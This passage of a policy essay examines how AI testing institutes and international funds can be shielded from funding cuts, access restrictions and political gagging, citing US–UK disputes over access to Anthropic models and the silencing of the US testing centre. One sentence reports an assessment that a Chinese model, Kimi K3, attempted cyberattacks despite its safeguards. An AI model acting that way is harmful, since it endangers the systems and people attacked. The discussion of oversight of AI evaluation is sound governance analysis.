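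Health funds that depend on voluntary contributions suffered too. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding the vaccine fund Gavi, although the previous administration had pledged at least $1.58 billion over five years. The Global Fund kept its American support but could no longer count on donors to pay their pledges in full. In mid-2025 it cut $1.43 billion from grants that countries were already spending. That November, donors pledged $11.3 billion for the next three years, against a target of $18 billion.

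A treaty obliges members of the United Nations to fund it, and the United States is supposed to provide 22% of the regular budget. At the end of 2025 members owed that budget a record $1.57 billion, and the United States owed most of it. Peacekeeping has a separate budget with the same problem, and in October 2025 UN officials said they would have to send home about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions.

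A UN budget rule makes the shortage worse. The UN has to credit members with money it budgeted but didn't spend, even if it never received that money because other members didn't pay.

### Why a duty to pay doesn't guarantee payment

The UN can't force a member to pay, and losing the right to vote in the General Assembly matters little to a government that has decided to ignore the Assembly.

The donor country's own law may not help much either. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4 billion of foreign aid it had already approved. He asked so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. A judge ordered the government to spend it, but on 26 September the Supreme Court blocked that order because it thought the aid organisations that had sued probably had no right to enforce the spending law in this way. The money expired four days later.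 *Actions Taken by U.S. Representative Ed Case in Opposition to Trump Administration* (Office of Rep. Ed Case, 2026) lists lawsuits that Case supported against a wider spending freeze and against the closure of the US foreign aid agency.

Suppose an AI fund with £100 million a year gets £22 million from one government, which then stops paying. If the money was an assessed contribution, the fund loses the cash immediately but keeps a claim against the government. Such a claim can be worth something, but the debtor may win concessions in return for paying. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay $926 million of old debts to the UN only in return for reforms, including a cut in the US share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

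A multi-year pledge helps a fund plan, but donors usually pay it in instalments, and a new government may drop it, as happened to Gavi. Gavi also benefits from a stronger, legally binding kind of pledge. Since 2006 the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has sold bonds backed by these pledges, some of which run for 20 years or more, so that Gavi can spend the money straight away. A government that stopped paying would default on a debt that bondholders rely on, which finance ministries take more seriously than breaking a pledge made at a conference. The drawbacks are that the bonds carry interest and that later managers find some of their income already spent.

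A reserve works whatever the donor's reasons for leaving. With a reserve of £44 million, the AI fund could replace the missing £22 million a year for two years, which may be long enough to find another donor or at least to avoid dismissing testers in the middle of their work. But to have a reserve, the fund needs its members to let it keep unspent money, which the UN's rule on credits discourages.

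An endowment gives the most protection but costs the most. If the fund invests its endowment and spends 4% of it a year, it needs £550 million to replace the missing £22 million permanently, and £2.5 billion to do without donors. A gift of £100 million would pay for one basic testing team costing £4 million a year. Donors who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years would probably rather see the £100 million spent now. A government that endows a fund also gives up its influence over it, which makes the fund more independent but makes it hard for anyone to correct the fund if it does poor work.

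### British testers without the American models

The UK's AI Security Institute didn't lose its money in 2026, but for a time it lost access to at least one important model.

In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. It published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. But this access was voluntary, and American officials were taking more interest in who saw such models first. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that an order Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners. The order also says it creates no mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs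 AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal authority and technical evaluations behind the decision, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. In August, a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) still contained questions about the process and standards the administration used to limit access to advanced models.

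On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. His letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give international partners access as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

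On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that the report relied on a senior US official and another unnamed person, and that neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In a more guarded public statement, the British government said that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

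Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the US official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, which is a reasonable enough reason. The request may also explain why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor de Zoete said so publicly.

The restriction seems to have been short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the same month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. He told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed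 about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

### What a bigger budget can buy

The British institute has about £66 million a year, according to Mint, roughly eight times the American institute's allocation. It still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, because the company that owned the model was American.

Money can make up for a delay in access, at least partly. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before release and only American agencies have it for the first 30, which leaves the institute 15. If a full examination takes 300 days of one person's work, ten testers would need 30 days, but twenty could finish in time if they can divide the work evenly. If the developer doesn't share the model at all, hiring more testers won't help, because they can't examine it.

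The institute could instead wait for the release and buy access to the public version. By then the model may already be doing harm, and the public version usually has safeguards that hide what the model could do without them. The institute also couldn't buy access to a model that the developer offers only to selected American organisations. Budgets matter more for models that anyone can download, since testing those takes enough computers but not the developer's permission.

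### Four days in charge

The American institute could test American models, but it lost much of its freedom to tell the public about them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was recently renamed, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026. He left after four days, according to a letter in which Representative Ro Khanna asks the commerce secretary for the official reason (Khanna, 2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked Burns to resign and that some officials blamed its feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

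In May the department deleted a web page about the institute's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Trump's new order. Testing continued internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

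The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't forbid the institute to publish. It tells security agencies and the Treasury to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the security work but asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible. He argues that open findings help other researchers (Budd, 2026).

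The halt was partial. In July the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. One report doesn't establish a pattern, but if the US institute published only its findings on Chinese models, readers would get a false idea of which models are dangerous, even if every sentence in its reports were true.

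By November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, says that it had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the institute more money and influence. This is possible, since Transformer found that the institute had played only a small part in the decision to block Anthropic's models. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, still lists testing and evaluation among its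 work.

### A right to publish

An AI fund could give institutes the right, in its grant terms, to publish their results within 60 days. A university could ask a court to enforce this right, but a government institute would struggle to, because it would have to sue its own ministry. In the US, the institute's staff would also have little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment doesn't cover what public employees say as part of their official duties.

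It would be better for the fund itself to hold the right to publish, especially if it is based in another country. The government could object that a detailed report would show attackers how to use the model. That is a good reason to remove working instructions for an attack, but not to conceal that the safeguards failed. The grant could let the government remove dangerous details as long as the published version discloses the removal and names the model.

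A law protects publication more strongly than a grant does, but someone has to enforce it. The Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons has a legal duty to put its annual reports online, but it removed them from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. The defence secretary had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Two members of Congress wrote to demand answers.

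Such letters are easy to ignore. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department hadn't formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Members of the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas on their own.

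An agency's internal rules are even weaker. Senator Ron Wyden says that in August the department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. He warns that the change could affect NIST and the department's other scientific agencies (Wyden, 2026).

### Copies in other countries

If an institute sends its results to two foreign institutes as soon as it finishes a test, its government can't hide them by later ordering it to keep quiet. This safeguard, which the Moscow doping laboratory lacked, works without a court because any of the three institutes can publish the results.

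A government can still forbid the transfer beforehand, on the grounds that the results are classified or export-controlled. The foreign institutes may also stay silent out of caution. A British institute that has just regained access to American models has a reason not to publish something the US government wants kept secret, and it already shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The fund should therefore choose at least one holder that doesn't depend on the same developers or the same ally. That holder must also be able to keep dangerous material safe, which narrows the choice considerably.

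### A director who is hard to dismiss

A five-year term would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days. A dismissed director could ask a court for the job back if the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. An elected government could object that voters chose it to run the executive branch and that it must be able to replace officials who won't follow its policy.

American courts are quite sympathetic to that objection. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited the president's power to fire the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It left more room to protect officials who have limited duties and don't make policy, so an institute that only tests models would have a better case for such protection than one that also licenses them. Even then, the president might fire the institute's head first and defend the decision later. The list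 of lawsuits from Rep. Ed Case's office includes several over attempts to fire members of independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission.

A government can also leave the post empty and temporarily put a more obliging official in charge. To prevent this, the law would have to say who takes over, such as a deputy whom an independent board has already approved. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write the institute into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the institute harder to abolish, but the Pentagon's testing office also had a legal basis, which did not fully protect it.

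### Tying access to the money

Governments that join an AI fund could agree that every institute it pays may examine models developed in their countries. The developers would sign matching contracts. To meet the American concern about security, a developer's home country could get the model first for up to 30 days. The other institutes would then get access automatically unless that country's government gave specific written reasons against it. The institutes could test on the developer's computers, so nobody would have to send the model's weights abroad.

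The fund could sue a developer that broke its contract. But if the US government imposed export controls, the developer would have to obey them, and a court would probably excuse the breach. The other governments could take the United States to arbitration only if it had already agreed to arbitration, and it could still refuse to comply with the ruling. Cutting off the American institute's grant would only punish its testers.

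Other governments are in a stronger position if they have a large market. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, and a company that wants European customers has a good reason to cooperate. That incentive is weaker for a model like Mythos 5.1, because a developer that doesn't offer a model in Europe has no European sales of it to lose.
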